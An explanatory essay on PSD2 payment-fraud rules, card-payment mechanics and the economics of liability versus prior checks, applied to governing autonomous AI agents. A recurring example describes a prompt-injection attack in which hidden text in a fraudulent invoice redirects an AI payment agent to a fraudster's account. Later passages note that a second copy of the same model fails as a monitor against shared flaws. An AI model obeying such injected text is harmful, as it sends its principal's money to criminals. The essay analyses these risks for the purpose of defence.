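# Prior authorization or liability for losses: payment fraud rules as models for governing autonomous AI agents

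## The two regimes and how a payment works

Payment fraud rules determine which payments someone has to check before the money moves, and who covers the loss when a fraudulent one gets through. Banks, shops and lawmakers have worked on both questions for decades. People who design controls for AI agents (software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions for a person or firm) now face much the same questions.

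Arzu Abbasova gives an example in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank. A very small business lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, a trick security researchers call prompt injection. The agent is now about to pay the wrong supplier. Say the amount is £800.

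In one version of the story, the firm's accounting software applies a fixed test to every outgoing payment, checking that the account number matches the one on file for the supplier. Because this one doesn't match, the software holds the payment until the owner rings the supplier and learns that its account hasn't changed, so nobody loses £800. But the test also delays payments to every honest supplier who really has moved banks, and the owner has to make those calls too.

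The other version has no such test, so honest payments go through without a phone call. The £800 also leaves at once, and the owner finds out weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money. The loss then falls on whichever party the rules specify, perhaps the owner's bank, the company that sold the agent, or the owner. Under existing US law, an AI system cannot be legally responsible when a payment goes wrong (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026), so a person or a firm must bear the loss.

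*Ex ante authorization* is a rule that an action must pass a check or receive permission before it takes effect. *Ex post loss-bearing* is a rule that lets the action proceed and assigns any resulting loss to a named party afterwards. Loss-bearing compensates victims, and it also gives a bank that expects to pay for bad transfers a reason to look for them, while letting the bank decide how hard to look. Economists call a broader version of this pair regulation and liability. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two as ways of controlling accident risks.

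Real regimes mix prior authorization with liability for losses, which Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, showed is often sensible for a simplified world of accidents. European payment law is the standard example of checking first. Article 97 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), usually called PSD2, requires payment service providers (banks and other regulated firms that carry out payments) to apply strong customer authentication, a test with two independent proofs of identity, when a payer starts an electronic payment. But Article 74 of the same directive assigns losses. If the payer's provider doesn't require strong authentication, the payer bears no loss unless the payer acted fraudulently. If the shop or its bank fails to accept strong authentication, that party must refund the payer's provider. Whoever skips the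 check bears the loss, which the card industry calls a liability shift.

American law relies more on liability, making banks and merchants pay for much of the fraud. American card payments still pass through many automated checks, because the firms that stand to lose money want them. It's therefore more useful to distinguish the regimes by who chose the checks, a legislator or a firm protecting its own money, than by whether checks exist.

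PSD2 is being replaced. The Council of the EU adopted a successor package on 29 October 2026, according to *Ue*, an Italian newswire item from Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. The new regulation's measures start to apply only 18 to 21 months after publication.

### Proving identity and giving consent

Authentication is proof that a person or device is who or what it claims to be. Authorization is consent to a particular payment or action. People often confuse the two, and many legal arguments depend on the difference. A thief who persuades a customer to read out a one-time code can use it to pass authentication, but the customer has not consented to the thief's purchase. A customer can also consent to a payment without proving their identity, for example by tapping a card to buy a coffee.

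When a customer denies having authorized a payment, PSD2 distinguishes authentication from authorization. Under the first paragraph of Article 72, the provider must prove that the payment was properly authenticated, accurately recorded and not affected by a technical fault (Better Regulation, *Article 72 Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions*). Under the second paragraph, which the legal reference site Lawplayer reproduces, a record that someone used the card or app does not necessarily prove that the customer consented. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank agree, in a footnote to the EBA's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, that nobody can automatically assume an authenticated transaction was also authorized.

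The distinction between authentication and authorization also matters for agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) request public comment on each separately. On authentication, they ask what would count as strong proof of an agent's identity, and how to issue and revoke its keys. On authorization, they ask how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action, and how to keep its permissions to a minimum when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

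In the invoice example, the agent identified itself with valid credentials, and the bank would have been right to conclude that the instruction came from the customer's own software. But it is doubtful whether the owner's consent to "pay routine invoices" covered paying a stranger's account.

### One card purchase, step by step

Suppose someone buys a €60 pair of shoes online by card. This is called a remote, or card-not-present, payment. Besides the payer and the merchant, it involves the issuer (the bank that issued the payer's card), the acquirer (the bank that handles the merchant's card payments) and a network such as Mastercard or Visa, which carries messages between the banks and sets the rules. The network does not deal with the merchant directly. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013), a tutorial for Federal Reserve analysts, reports that Mastercard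 wants a regulated bank to sponsor each merchant because merchants have historically had less capital than banks and lighter supervision.

The purchase then runs like this:

1. The payer types in the card details. The shop can check here, by asking for the three-digit code on the back of the card or turning away an order that looks odd. In Europe the issuer may also have to apply strong customer authentication at this point.
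2. A payment gateway, the software that links the shop to the banking system, encrypts the details and passes them to the acquirer. Gateways can screen for fraud as well, and Lloyds Bank's *How online payments work*, a guide for merchants, advises choosing one that manages fraud well.
3. The acquirer sends a request for the money through the network to the issuer. Automated fraud controls can run along the way.
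4. The issuer tests whether the card is valid, whether the account is open and in good standing, and whether it has €60 to spend. It approves or refuses.
5. The shop sends its approved sales to the acquirer in a batch, typically at least once a day, and the network sorts them by issuer. This is clearing.
6. The network works out what each bank owes or should receive overall, and moves only the net amounts. This is settlement.

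The card industry calls the answer in step 4 an "authorization", but "issuer approval" is clearer, because the message records the bank's willingness to pay and is not evidence that the cardholder consented.

All of this checking can be automated, except for any test the payer has to complete. Mastercard put its network's average response time at 130 milliseconds in 2012. Settlement is much slower. In the credit card process Herbst-Murphy describes, the clearing data follow the approval by some hours, so a shop can still cancel an order before the goods leave the warehouse. A shop that sells downloads doesn't have this time because it delivers the product immediately.

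Now suppose that a thief typed in those card details, and the shoes are gone. The cardholder reports the charge to the issuer. The issuer can refund the customer and absorb the €60, or it can try to pass the loss back with a chargeback, which reverses a disputed card payment through the network. The issuer submits the dispute through the network to the acquirer, and the merchant may contest it. If the dispute succeeds, the network takes €60 out of the acquirer's next settlement and credits the issuer. The acquirer then normally seeks the money from the merchant.

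If the shop has gone bust, the acquirer pays. If an issuing bank fails before settling, Mastercard pays the acquirers from its reserves, and its agreements let it spread a very large shortfall across the remaining banks. As of 2013 it had never needed to do that. Much of the credibility of the liability rules depends on these guarantees, because assigning a loss to someone who can't pay it doesn't settle who bears it.

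Chargebacks also cover disputes unrelated to stolen cards, such as goods that never arrive or subscription charges that continue after the customer has cancelled. Herbst-Murphy cites one processor's estimate that chargebacks made up half of one percent of US card volume in 2008, or about $15 billion, but this is not a fraud rate because it includes those other disputes.

### Counting fraud, and two ways to commit it

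Fraud rates are so low that the industry measures them in basis points. A basis point is one hundredth of one percent, or one cent per €100. The EBA counted about 111 billion payments in 2024 with cards from the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbours). About 17 million of those were fraudulent, which is roughly one in 6,500, or 1.5 basis points. By value, the rate was 3.3 basis points, because the average fraudulent card payment was €76 and the average card payment was only €36. The choice of measure alone can make a system look twice as safe, so anyone comparing two published rates needs to know which measure each one uses.

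The totals also combine two different crimes. In unauthorized fraud, the criminal makes the payment without the payer's consent, for example with stolen card details. In authorized push payment (APP) fraud, the criminal tricks the victim into sending the money. More than 90% of card fraud by value was unauthorized, with fraudsters issuing the payment order themselves. By contrast, manipulation of the payer accounted for 74% of bank transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier.

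Authentication works well against a thief with stolen details, who usually doesn't have the owner's phone or fingerprint. It is much less effective against APP fraud, because the real customer is the one authenticating. A check that catches APP fraud has to cover where the money is going, as the account-number test did in the invoice example.

Customers bore around 85% of the losses from transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38% for card fraud. The EBA tentatively links this gap to different liability rules and different chances of redress.

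The agent with the doctored invoice looks more like an APP victim than a stolen card, except that the fraudster deceived software. British refund rules define an APP scam as one that deceives a "consumer", and RUSI notes that they leave unclear whether deceiving software counts.

### Why payments make a useful comparison, and where it breaks down

The 2024 card figure is equivalent to about 3,500 payments a second, most of them small, which is too many for human reviewers to approve one by one. AI agents raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use the company's Claude models, including its coding agent, Claude Code. Newer users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. In traffic from business customers and developers,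 a human had some involvement in 87% of tool calls (single actions such as running a command) on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic says this is probably partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The data come from one company around the start of 2026, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction.

Payment fraud is also unusually well documented. PSD2 requires providers to report fraud statistics at least once a year, broken down by type of payment. Public data on agents are much more limited. Anthropic could see only its own traffic, and it relied on Claude to estimate how risky each action was. The same big card networks also operate under both European and American law, so comparing the two regions is close to a natural experiment, though a rough one because shopping habits and card types differ as well.

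The comparison's big weakness is that payment losses are mostly limited and financial. An account balance or card limit caps the loss, the amount is exact, and a refund repairs most of the damage. The harm from many agent actions is harder to cap, measure or refund. The riskier groups of actions in Anthropic's sample included moving containers of metallic sodium in laboratories, retrieving patients' medical records and patching live web applications, though some of these may have been simulations. A leaked medical record can't be reversed like a payment, and the patient may have no contract with anyone involved.

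Only 0.8% of the actions in that sample appeared irreversible, but that is 80 basis points in card terms, and about 8,000 actions in a sample of just under a million tool calls. The figure covers actions that appeared impossible to undo, whether or not they did damage. An email to a customer counts, so most of these actions may be harmless.

In Shavell's model, liability for losses gives people too little reason to take care when the harm could exceed what they own, or when victims might not sue, for instance because they can't trace the harm to its source. Card payments largely avoid both problems because a bank covers losses the shop can't pay and every transaction is recorded. If an AI agent injures a stranger, there may be no one able to pay for the harm and no clear evidence of what caused it. Experience with card fraud is therefore a poor guide to how well liability would work for such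 harms.

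## When prior checks cost less than later liability

In 1984, Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, published an analysis of how to choose between liability and regulation, with accidents and pollution in mind. He listed four considerations: whether the injurer may be unable to pay, who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer will face a suit, and what each system costs to run. He used "regulation" to mean a standard of care that a party must meet before it engages in an activity. Prior authorization is similar but applies to each action.

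### Four considerations

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the party creating the risk, so it works best where that party knows more than a regulator could. Shavell gives the example of someone felling a tree next to a neighbour's garage, where no public authority knows much about the tree. Regulation works better where the facts are common knowledge, such as the danger of speeding past a school, or where understanding them takes expertise that an agency has and a private party lacks, as with many health and environmental risks.

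Neither side may know much about a new technology. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that prior risk assessments cannot reliably anticipate AI harms that emerge only in real use, and that law should therefore pay more attention to what happens after harm. That is a good reason to have a compensation scheme ready, but a weaker reason to expect liability to prevent harm, because a firm won't spend money avoiding a loss it can't foresee.

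Regulation has an advantage over liability when a firm can't pay for the harm it causes. A firm with €10,000 loses no more from a €50,000 accident than from a €10,000 one, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger accident. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) lists several responses besides safety regulation: minimum asset requirements, criminal liability, and liability for another party with some control over the injurer.

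Regulation also has an advantage when victims are unlikely to sue. They may not sue over harms that are hard to trace, take years to appear, or are too small for each victim to justify hiring a lawyer. Courts can partly compensate by raising damages. If injurers pay only a quarter of the time, quadruple damages restore their incentive to take care, provided they can afford them. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) describes the argument that AI harms suit prior regulation because, like public health harms, they often go unnoticed or are hard to measure. Payment fraud losses, such as £800 sent to a stranger's account, are much easier to notice.

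Liability is usually cheaper to administer than prior checks because it costs money only after harm occurs, whereas inspections and permits cost money whether or not anyone is harmed. But each liability case is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly reports that victims get roughly half of the money awarded in tort litigation, compared with an estimated 85% under the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, an administrative alternative to the courts. Liability's cost advantage is therefore largest when accidents are rare and prior checks need human inspectors, and smaller when a few lines of software can do the checking.

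### Using a standard and liability together

Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, illustrates the basic trade-off with an accident that would cost 100. Without precautions, it has a 15% chance of happening, so the expected loss is 15. Spending 3 on care cuts the chance to 10%, for a total cost of 13. Spending 6 cuts it to 8%, for a total of 14. Spending 3 is best, even though spending 6 would prevent more accidents. Under strict liability, injurers have to pay for all the harm they cause, so they face the same totals and also choose to spend 3.

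Shavell's companion model of joint use explains why this can fail. Each party spends some amount *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises. The harm *h* differs between parties, and only the party itself knows its own *h*. The regulator knows how harms are distributed but not which party has which *h*, so it has to set one standard for everybody. The best single standard suits a party of average risk, so it requires too much care from safer parties and too little from more dangerous ones.

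Under liability alone, a party with assets *y* and a probability *q* of facing suit chooses *x* to minimize

*x* + *p(x)* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the party's assets. If *q* is below 1, or the assets don't cover the harm, the party spends too little. But more dangerous parties still spend more than safer ones, up to the point where the harm exceeds their assets.

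When a regulatory standard and liability both apply, everyone must meet the standard, and the more dangerous parties may exceed it to limit what they could owe. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability, so the safest parties spend less on unnecessary precautions.

In Shavell's numerical example, possible harms range evenly from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best standard without liability requires $86.12 of care. The results depend on how much the parties own and how often victims sue:

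| Assets | Chance of suit | Better if used alone | Best standard if both apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Standard | $86.12 |

In the bottom row, liability adds nothing. Shavell's figures fit an accident probability of *e*^(−*x*/10), where *x* is the number of dollars spent on care. A party that could cause $100,000 of harm should ideally spend about $92. With $60,000 in assets and even odds of a suit, it expects an accident to cost it only $30,000, which justifies about $80 of care. The standard already requires more than that, so the threat of liability doesn't change what anyone does.

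The model assumes that parties are risk-neutral and know how much harm they could cause, and it leaves out administrative costs. In an extension, the regulator knows something about the danger that the parties don't, and regulation becomes more attractive if they underestimate it. Adding regulation to liability doesn't improve the outcome if every injurer can pay and will certainly face suit, because liability alone then gives the ideal result.

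Money also cannot fully compensate for some harms, such as death or serious injury, however rich the injurer is. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that when compensation is only partial and potential victims can affect their own exposure, the best policy may combine regulation with negligence liability.

### When firms can't predict the legal standard

Under negligence, the most common liability rule, injurers pay only if they took less care than a court thinks they should have. Firms that run AI agents have little idea what courts will expect. Scholars still disagree about whether liability should depend on fault. *Acting with AI* (2026) defends a fault-based approach against scholars who prefer strict or product liability. In one of its cases, the division of fault depends on whether conditions allowed meaningful human judgment, which an operator may find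 hard to predict.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, studied firms that are unsure whether a court would find them negligent. In their model, extra care reduces both the average cost of accidents and the chance that a court finds the firm negligent. Depending on how uncertain the firm is, it may take too little care or too much.

Suppose the ideal precaution is ten tests before releasing a product, and a firm expects courts to require about ten. If it is almost sure of that number, it can run an eleventh test at little cost to avoid paying for an entire accident, so it tests too much. If a court might require anything from two to thirty, the firm tests too little, because one more test hardly changes its odds of being held liable and it has a fair chance of escaping liability with fewer than ten. In an earlier version of the paper,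 Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) give genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty and car accidents as an example of little.

According to the published abstract, prior regulation can correct the inefficiencies of negligence, but the propositions in the 1987 version are narrower. A minimum standard always leads the firm to take more care, which helps if the firm was taking too little and makes things worse if it was already too cautious. Where a minimum helps, the regulator should generally set it below the ideal level of care, because the remaining fear of liability will push the firm above the minimum.

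In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) suggest that regulation could reduce excessive caution. In their model, courts make errors, which makes lawsuits unpredictable and discourages useful innovation. They propose that complying with a prior safety standard should reduce a firm's liability, or in some situations remove it. Passing a specified check would then give an agent operator legal protection as well as a cost.

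Kolstad and his co-authors assume that injurers always face suit and can always pay, which removes Shavell's two problems. They also assume that firms know the minimum standard and that the regulator enforces it perfectly. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment also titled *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a gap in the proof. The model uses average accident losses instead of average losses in the cases where a court finds the firm liable, which may be larger. The proof works if damages equal the harm expected beforehand instead of the actual harm, and if the accident probability doesn't depend on the uncertain factor that shapes the court's view. Ewerhart and Schmitz consider these assumptions mild. The assumption about damages fits card disputes poorly, because the bank reverses the actual amount.

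### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Ben-Shahar (1997) covers this idea in *Causation and Forseeability*, a survey of the economics of causation. The idea is attractive because a court or legislature only has to identify the party best placed to compare precautions with losses, and can leave that party to work out the ideal precaution.

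In the doctored invoice case, the genuine supplier could have done very little. The owner could have made a phone call, which would have cost perhaps £3 in time. The company that sold the accounting software could have added an account-number test for all its customers, at perhaps a penny per payment. If those guesses are right, the software company should bear the £800 loss. It could then raise its price slightly, or refuse to cover customers who turn the test off.

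However, it's often unclear which party can prevent a loss at the lowest cost. Garoupa and Dari-Mattiacci (2007), in *Least Cost Avoidance*, point out that parties who have to act quickly may not know which of them can do so, and that regulation can then give better incentives. Two firms may each assume that the other is checking. The party that can prevent a loss at the lowest cost may also be unable to pay for it afterward.

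Some accidents happen even when everyone takes proper care. In *Sharing Residual Liability*, Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) revisit Calabresi's idea and consider who bears these losses, because that affects both how often people engage in the risky activity and how carefully they do it.

### A break-even rule for one action

The same reasoning gives a simple test for a single payment, or for any other action whose harm has a price. Let *p* be the chance that the action causes harm, and *L* the loss that nobody can recover afterwards. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A check that prevents a share *r* of the harm reduces this to *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, but adds a cost *c*, which includes delay and good actions wrongly blocked. The check is worth having if

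*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

This is close to the negligence test that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 American case, which compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm times its size.

Suppose a €20 online purchase has a one in 1,000 chance of being fraudulent. (These numbers are all invented.) The shop could ask the buyer to confirm the purchase on a phone, which would stop 80% of the fraud. The benefit is 0.001 × 0.8 × €20, or 1.6 cents per purchase. But if 2% of honest buyers give up at this step, and each lost sale costs the shop €4 in profit, the shop loses 8 cents per purchase. Time and processing add 2 cents, for a total cost of 10 cents. The confirmation is worth it only if the chance of fraud exceeds about one in 160.

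A silent automatic test might catch only half of the fraud, for a benefit of 1 cent. If it costs a tenth of a cent to run and wrongly blocks one honest buyer in 1,000, its total cost is about half a cent, so the shop should use the weaker test.

Another example is an irreversible €50,000 bank transfer with the same one in 1,000 chance of fraud. Phoning the recipient on a number already on file costs €10 in staff time and €5 in delay. The check also wrongly holds up 1% of honest transfers, at €200 each, which adds an average of €2 per transfer.

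| Action and check | Benefit (*p* × *r* × *L*) | Cost (*c*) | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 purchase, buyer confirms | 1.6 cents | 10 cents | No |
| €20 purchase, silent test | 1 cent | 0.5 cents | Yes |
| €50,000 transfer, phone call | €40 | €17 | Yes |

The result for the transfer depends on the money being unrecoverable. If the bank could usually get 90% of it back from the fraudster's account, *L* would be €5,000 and the call would be worth only €4. A refund from the bank's own funds wouldn't reduce society's *L*, because it would only move the €50,000 loss from the customer to the bank.

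A firm and society can therefore disagree about whether a check is worth its cost. Suppose the firm making the transfer is moving someone else's money, has €10,000 in assets, and would have to pay for only half of the losses it causes. For the firm, the phone call prevents an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.5 × €10,000, which is €4. It will skip the €17 call even though the call is worth €40 to society. Shavell's two problems with liability reduce the firm's benefit from checking, and a compulsory check is one way to correct this.

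The rule also shows why it helps to check selectively. Suppose one in 1,000 routine £800 invoices is fraudulent, and a phone call catches 90% of the fraud. Calling about every invoice would then prevent an average loss of 72 pence per call, which doesn't cover the £3 cost of calling. But if one in 50 £800 invoices with changed bank details is fraudulent, calling about those would prevent an average loss of £14.40 per call. A cheap automatic test for changed bank details can therefore identify the few payments that justify a call.

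### What changes when an agent acts thousands of times

Repeating an action 10,000 times multiplies both sides of the inequality by 10,000, so frequency alone doesn't change whether a check is worthwhile, but it does multiply the cost of choosing wrongly. If a person paid €30 an hour spends a minute approving each €20 purchase, each approval costs 50 cents, which hardly anyone would notice for a single purchase. For an agent that makes 10,000 purchases a day, the approvals cost €5,000 a day and occupy about 21 people full time. With fraud still at one in 1,000 purchases, they could save at most €200 a day.

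Automatic checks become more worthwhile as volume grows because much of their cost is fixed. Suppose the silent test costs €20,000 to build. At a net benefit of half a cent per purchase, it would pay for itself after four million purchases. The agent would make that many in 400 days, but a small shop might never do so.

Frequent action also makes a weakness in negligence that Shavell describes matter more. An operator who takes proper care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, and so has no reason to act less often. For example, an action might earn the operator 3 cents, require 1 cent of care, and still cause other people 4 cents of expected harm. The operator gains 2 cents each time, but society has a net loss of 2 cents. Over a million actions, the operator gains €20,000 and society's net loss is €20,000. Strict liability would make the operator stop, but a prior check wouldn't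 if the operator owes nothing for harm from actions that pass the check.

The break-even rule is also applied to one action at a time, so it doesn't account for the risk of many errors happening together. If the agent's 10,000 daily purchases go wrong independently, about ten will fail on a typical day, costing €200. A day with 30 failures would occur less than once in a million days. But if the same AI model makes every decision, one flaw or piece of hidden text could affect all of them. Suppose that every purchase fails on one day in 1,000 and none fail on other days. The average loss is still €200 a day, but the losses come €200,000 at a time.

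That makes the operator's inability to pay a more serious problem. With €50,000 in assets, it could cover the scattered failures as they occurred, but only a quarter of the single large loss. It therefore expects to pay €50 a day instead of €200, although the expected harm is the same.

Correlated errors can also make a check less effective than it appears. If a second copy of the same model reviews the agent's purchases, it may catch 90% of ordinary mistakes but almost none of those caused by a flaw both copies share. A fixed comparison of account numbers avoids this problem because it doesn't interpret the invoice's text.

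When errors are correlated, the break-even rule makes more sense for a whole day's purchases than for each purchase. Suppose a spending limit stops the agent once €2,000 of purchases fall outside its normal pattern. The limit would not prevent ten scattered failures totaling €200. On a day when every purchase fails, it would prevent about 99% of the €200,000 loss, which averages €198 a day if such days occur once in 1,000. A person has to review the agent's work only when it reaches the limit.

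## How Europe's mandatory authentication and its exemptions work

Article 97 of PSD2, a European Union directive, requires providers to apply strong customer authentication (SCA) when a payer logs in to an account online, starts an electronic payment, or does anything else remotely that could lead to fraud. PSD2 leaves the technical details to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which has applied since September 2019. Many shops and banks weren't ready by then, so the EBA let national authorities delay enforcement for online card payments until the end of 2020.

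### Two elements and a single-use code

Strong customer authentication (SCA) requires at least two elements from three categories: knowledge (something only the payer knows, such as a password), possession (something only the payer has, such as a phone) and inherence (a trait of the payer, such as a fingerprint). The European Banking Authority (EBA) does not accept the number and security code printed on a card as either knowledge or possession, because anyone who has seen the card can copy them.

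The elements must also be independent, so that breaking one doesn't weaken the other. Phones make this difficult, since a single handset may hold the bank's app, receive its text messages and read the owner's fingerprint. The regulation permits this, but providers must run the sensitive software in a separate secure environment and be able to detect tampering with the phone.

When the payer supplies both elements, the provider's system generates an authentication code. This is often a cryptographic value that the payer never sees, not the six digits in a text message. The code works only once, and nobody should be able to forge it or work it out from an earlier one. If an attempt fails, the provider must not reveal which element was wrong, and it must block further attempts after at most five consecutive failures. Someone trying to guess a random four-digit PIN would have a one in 2,000 chance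 of succeeding in five tries, and would still need the other element.

For remote payments, the payer must also see the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and any later change to either makes it invalid. This is called dynamic linking. A bank's app can compute the code by applying a cryptographic function to the amount, the payee's identity and a secret key stored on the phone. If malware then changes €60 to €600 or swaps in another payee, the bank's own calculation gives a different code, and the bank rejects the payment.

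One code can cover a batch of remote payments if it is specific to the total amount and the named payees. A firm can therefore approve 200 salaries with one fingerprint, but not 200 purchases that nobody has chosen yet.

Dynamic linking protects a payment from changes after the payer approves it, but it doesn't help a payer who approves the wrong payment. If the owner in the doctored invoice example had authenticated the £800 transfer personally, the code would have matched the fraudster's account.

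### A card purchase through 3-D Secure

Online card payments usually meet these requirements through 3-D Secure, a messaging standard from EMVCo, a company that the big card networks own. The three Ds are "domains": the merchant and its acquirer, the issuer, and the network that connects them. For the €60 pair of shoes, 3-D Secure adds a conversation between the shop and the issuer before the shop asks for the money:

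1. The shop's software sends an authentication request with the card number, the amount, the shop's identity, and details such as the delivery address and the type of device the buyer is using. The card network's directory server passes it to the issuer's authentication system.
2. The issuer's system compares these details with what it knows about the cardholder and estimates the risk. It then decides whether to challenge the buyer.
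3. If it doesn't, it tells the shop straight away that the authentication succeeded and supplies a cryptographic value as proof. The buyer sees only a short pause. The industry calls this the frictionless flow.
4. If it does, the shop's page opens a window from the issuer or hands the buyer over to the bank's app. The buyer sees the amount and the shop's name and approves the payment, for example with a fingerprint. The issuer's system then sends the result and the proof to the shop's software through the network.
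5. The shop attaches the proof to its ordinary request for issuer approval. The issuer verifies the proof and then decides separately whether to pay, so it can still refuse an authenticated buyer who has no money.

The frictionless flow normally doesn't count as SCA, because the buyer hasn't supplied two elements. It is lawful only if an exemption applies or the payment falls outside the SCA requirement. 3-D Secure carries the messages whether or not SCA takes place, so its use doesn't show whether the bank verified the buyer with two elements.

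The shop can influence the choice by stating in its 3-D Secure request that it prefers no challenge, for instance because its acquirer has already analysed the risk. It can also skip 3-D Secure and claim an exemption when it asks the issuer to approve the payment. The issuer may accept the exemption, refuse the payment, or send a "soft decline", after which the shop can try again with authentication. The issuer makes the final decision, so the shop cannot waive the check by itself.

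### What providers may exempt

Articles 10 to 18 of the European Commission's regulation contain the exemptions. The payment exemptions are all optional, so a provider that distrusts a payment can still authenticate the payer.

| Exemption | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Viewing a balance or the last 90 days of payments (Articles 10 and 10a) | SCA on first access, and again after 180 days |
| Contactless payment in person (Article 11) | Up to €50 each, and no more than €150 or five payments since the last SCA |
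| Fares and parking at unattended machines (Article 12) | No amount limit |
| Trusted beneficiaries (Article 13) | The payee is on a list that the payer created with SCA |
| Recurring payments (Article 14) | Same amount and same payee, with SCA when the series begins or changes |
| Transfers to oneself (Article 15) | Both accounts are with the same provider |
| Low-value remote payment (Article 16) | Up to €30 each, and no more than €100 or five payments since the last SCA |
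| Secure corporate processes (Article 17) | Business payers only, and the authorities accept the process as equally secure |
| Transaction risk analysis (Article 18) | Up to €100, €250 or €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate |

The contactless and low-value exemptions use a counter to limit losses. A provider can count either euros or payments, and each new authentication resets the count. On a literal reading of Article 16, which covers low-value payments, the payment in progress doesn't count toward the €100 limit. A thief using only the low-value exemption could therefore take up to €130 from a card if the issuer counts euros, or €180 if it counts payments. The thief could take more if the real cardholder keeps resetting the counter by authenticating other purchases. The issuer has to keep the count because no single shop can see payments made with the card elsewhere.

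The exemptions for trusted beneficiaries and recurring payments instead rely on the payer's earlier approval. Article 13 sets no limit on the amount of a payment to a trusted beneficiary, but the payer must authenticate to add a payee to the list. In a European version of the invoice example, an owner who kept such a list could pay regular suppliers without authenticating each time. The fraudster's new account number wouldn't be on the list, so this exemption wouldn't cover the £800 payment.

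Article 17 exempts companies whose systems send payment instructions to a bank through dedicated channels, often with no person present. Consumers can't use this exemption. The regulation sets no limit on the amount or number of payments, but the authorities must be satisfied that the process is at least as secure as PSD2 requires. This moves the prior check from each payment to the design of the system, which makes sense for a firm that sends thousands of payments in a night.

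### Payments that the merchant starts

An electricity company may charge a customer's card each month for the electricity used. The recurring exemption doesn't cover these charges because the amount varies. They are merchant-initiated transactions (MITs), card payments that the merchant triggers under an earlier agreement, without the customer there to approve each one.

The SCA duty applies to payments that the payer starts, so MITs fall outside it and aren't on the list of exemptions. The customer must still authenticate when setting up the mandate remotely with the bank's involvement, for instance by saving a card on the electricity company's website. After that, the merchant can charge the card without further authentication, and the limits in the table don't apply.

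PSD2 compensates for the missing check with a refund right. Under Article 76, a payer can recover a payment that the payee started if the mandate didn't specify the exact amount and the charge was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. Article 77 gives the payer eight weeks to ask. Someone whose usual electricity bill is €80 would have a good case against a charge of €800. So there is a prior check when the mandate is set up, but after that the payer has to notice any bad charge.

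Merchants that want to avoid authentication challenges have a reason to label ordinary purchases as merchant-initiated transactions (MITs). *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (2026), a short article by Berryman, a payments practitioner, points out that PSD2 doesn't define the term. A 3-D Secure message can include a label for the payment type, but the label records only what the sender claims. Under the Council's text for the next regulation, an MIT must happen "without any interaction or involvement of the payer", a test that will also matter for purchases by AI agents.

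### Transaction risk analysis and its fraud ceilings

The transaction risk analysis (TRA) exemption lets a provider skip SCA on payments that look safe, as long as its record shows that it is good at recognizing them. Either the issuer or the acquirer can use it, each relying on its own fraud rate. The regulation sets these ceilings:

| Largest payment the provider may exempt | Ceiling for remote card payments | Ceiling for remote credit transfers |
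|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% (13 basis points) | 0.015% (1.5 basis points) |
| €250 | 0.06% (6 basis points) | 0.01% (1 basis point) |
| €500 | 0.01% (1 basis point) | 0.005% (0.5 basis points) |

Besides having a good record, the provider must score each payment in real time, using the payer's past spending and other data. It can't use the exemption if it finds unusual behaviour, an unusual device or connection, malware, a known fraud pattern, an abnormal location for the payer or a high-risk location for the payee.

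The fraud rate is the value of all unauthorized or fraudulent remote payments of one type, divided by the value of all remote payments of that type, over a rolling 90 days. If a provider handles €1 billion of remote card payments in that period and €500,000 of them are fraudulent, its rate is 0.05%, or 5 basis points. The provider may then exempt card payments of up to €250, for which the ceiling is 6 basis points. To exempt payments of up to €500, for which the ceiling is 1 basis point, it would have to cut fraud to €100,000.

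The calculation includes both payments that went through SCA and exempted ones, so the exempted payments can be much riskier than the rest as long as the combined fraud rate stays within the ceiling. Suppose our provider authenticated €800 million of its payments, with €160,000 of fraud, and exempted the other €200 million, with €340,000 of fraud. The authenticated payments have a fraud rate of 2 basis points and the exempted ones 17, which is above every ceiling in the table. But the combined rate is still 5, so the provider may keep exempting payments.

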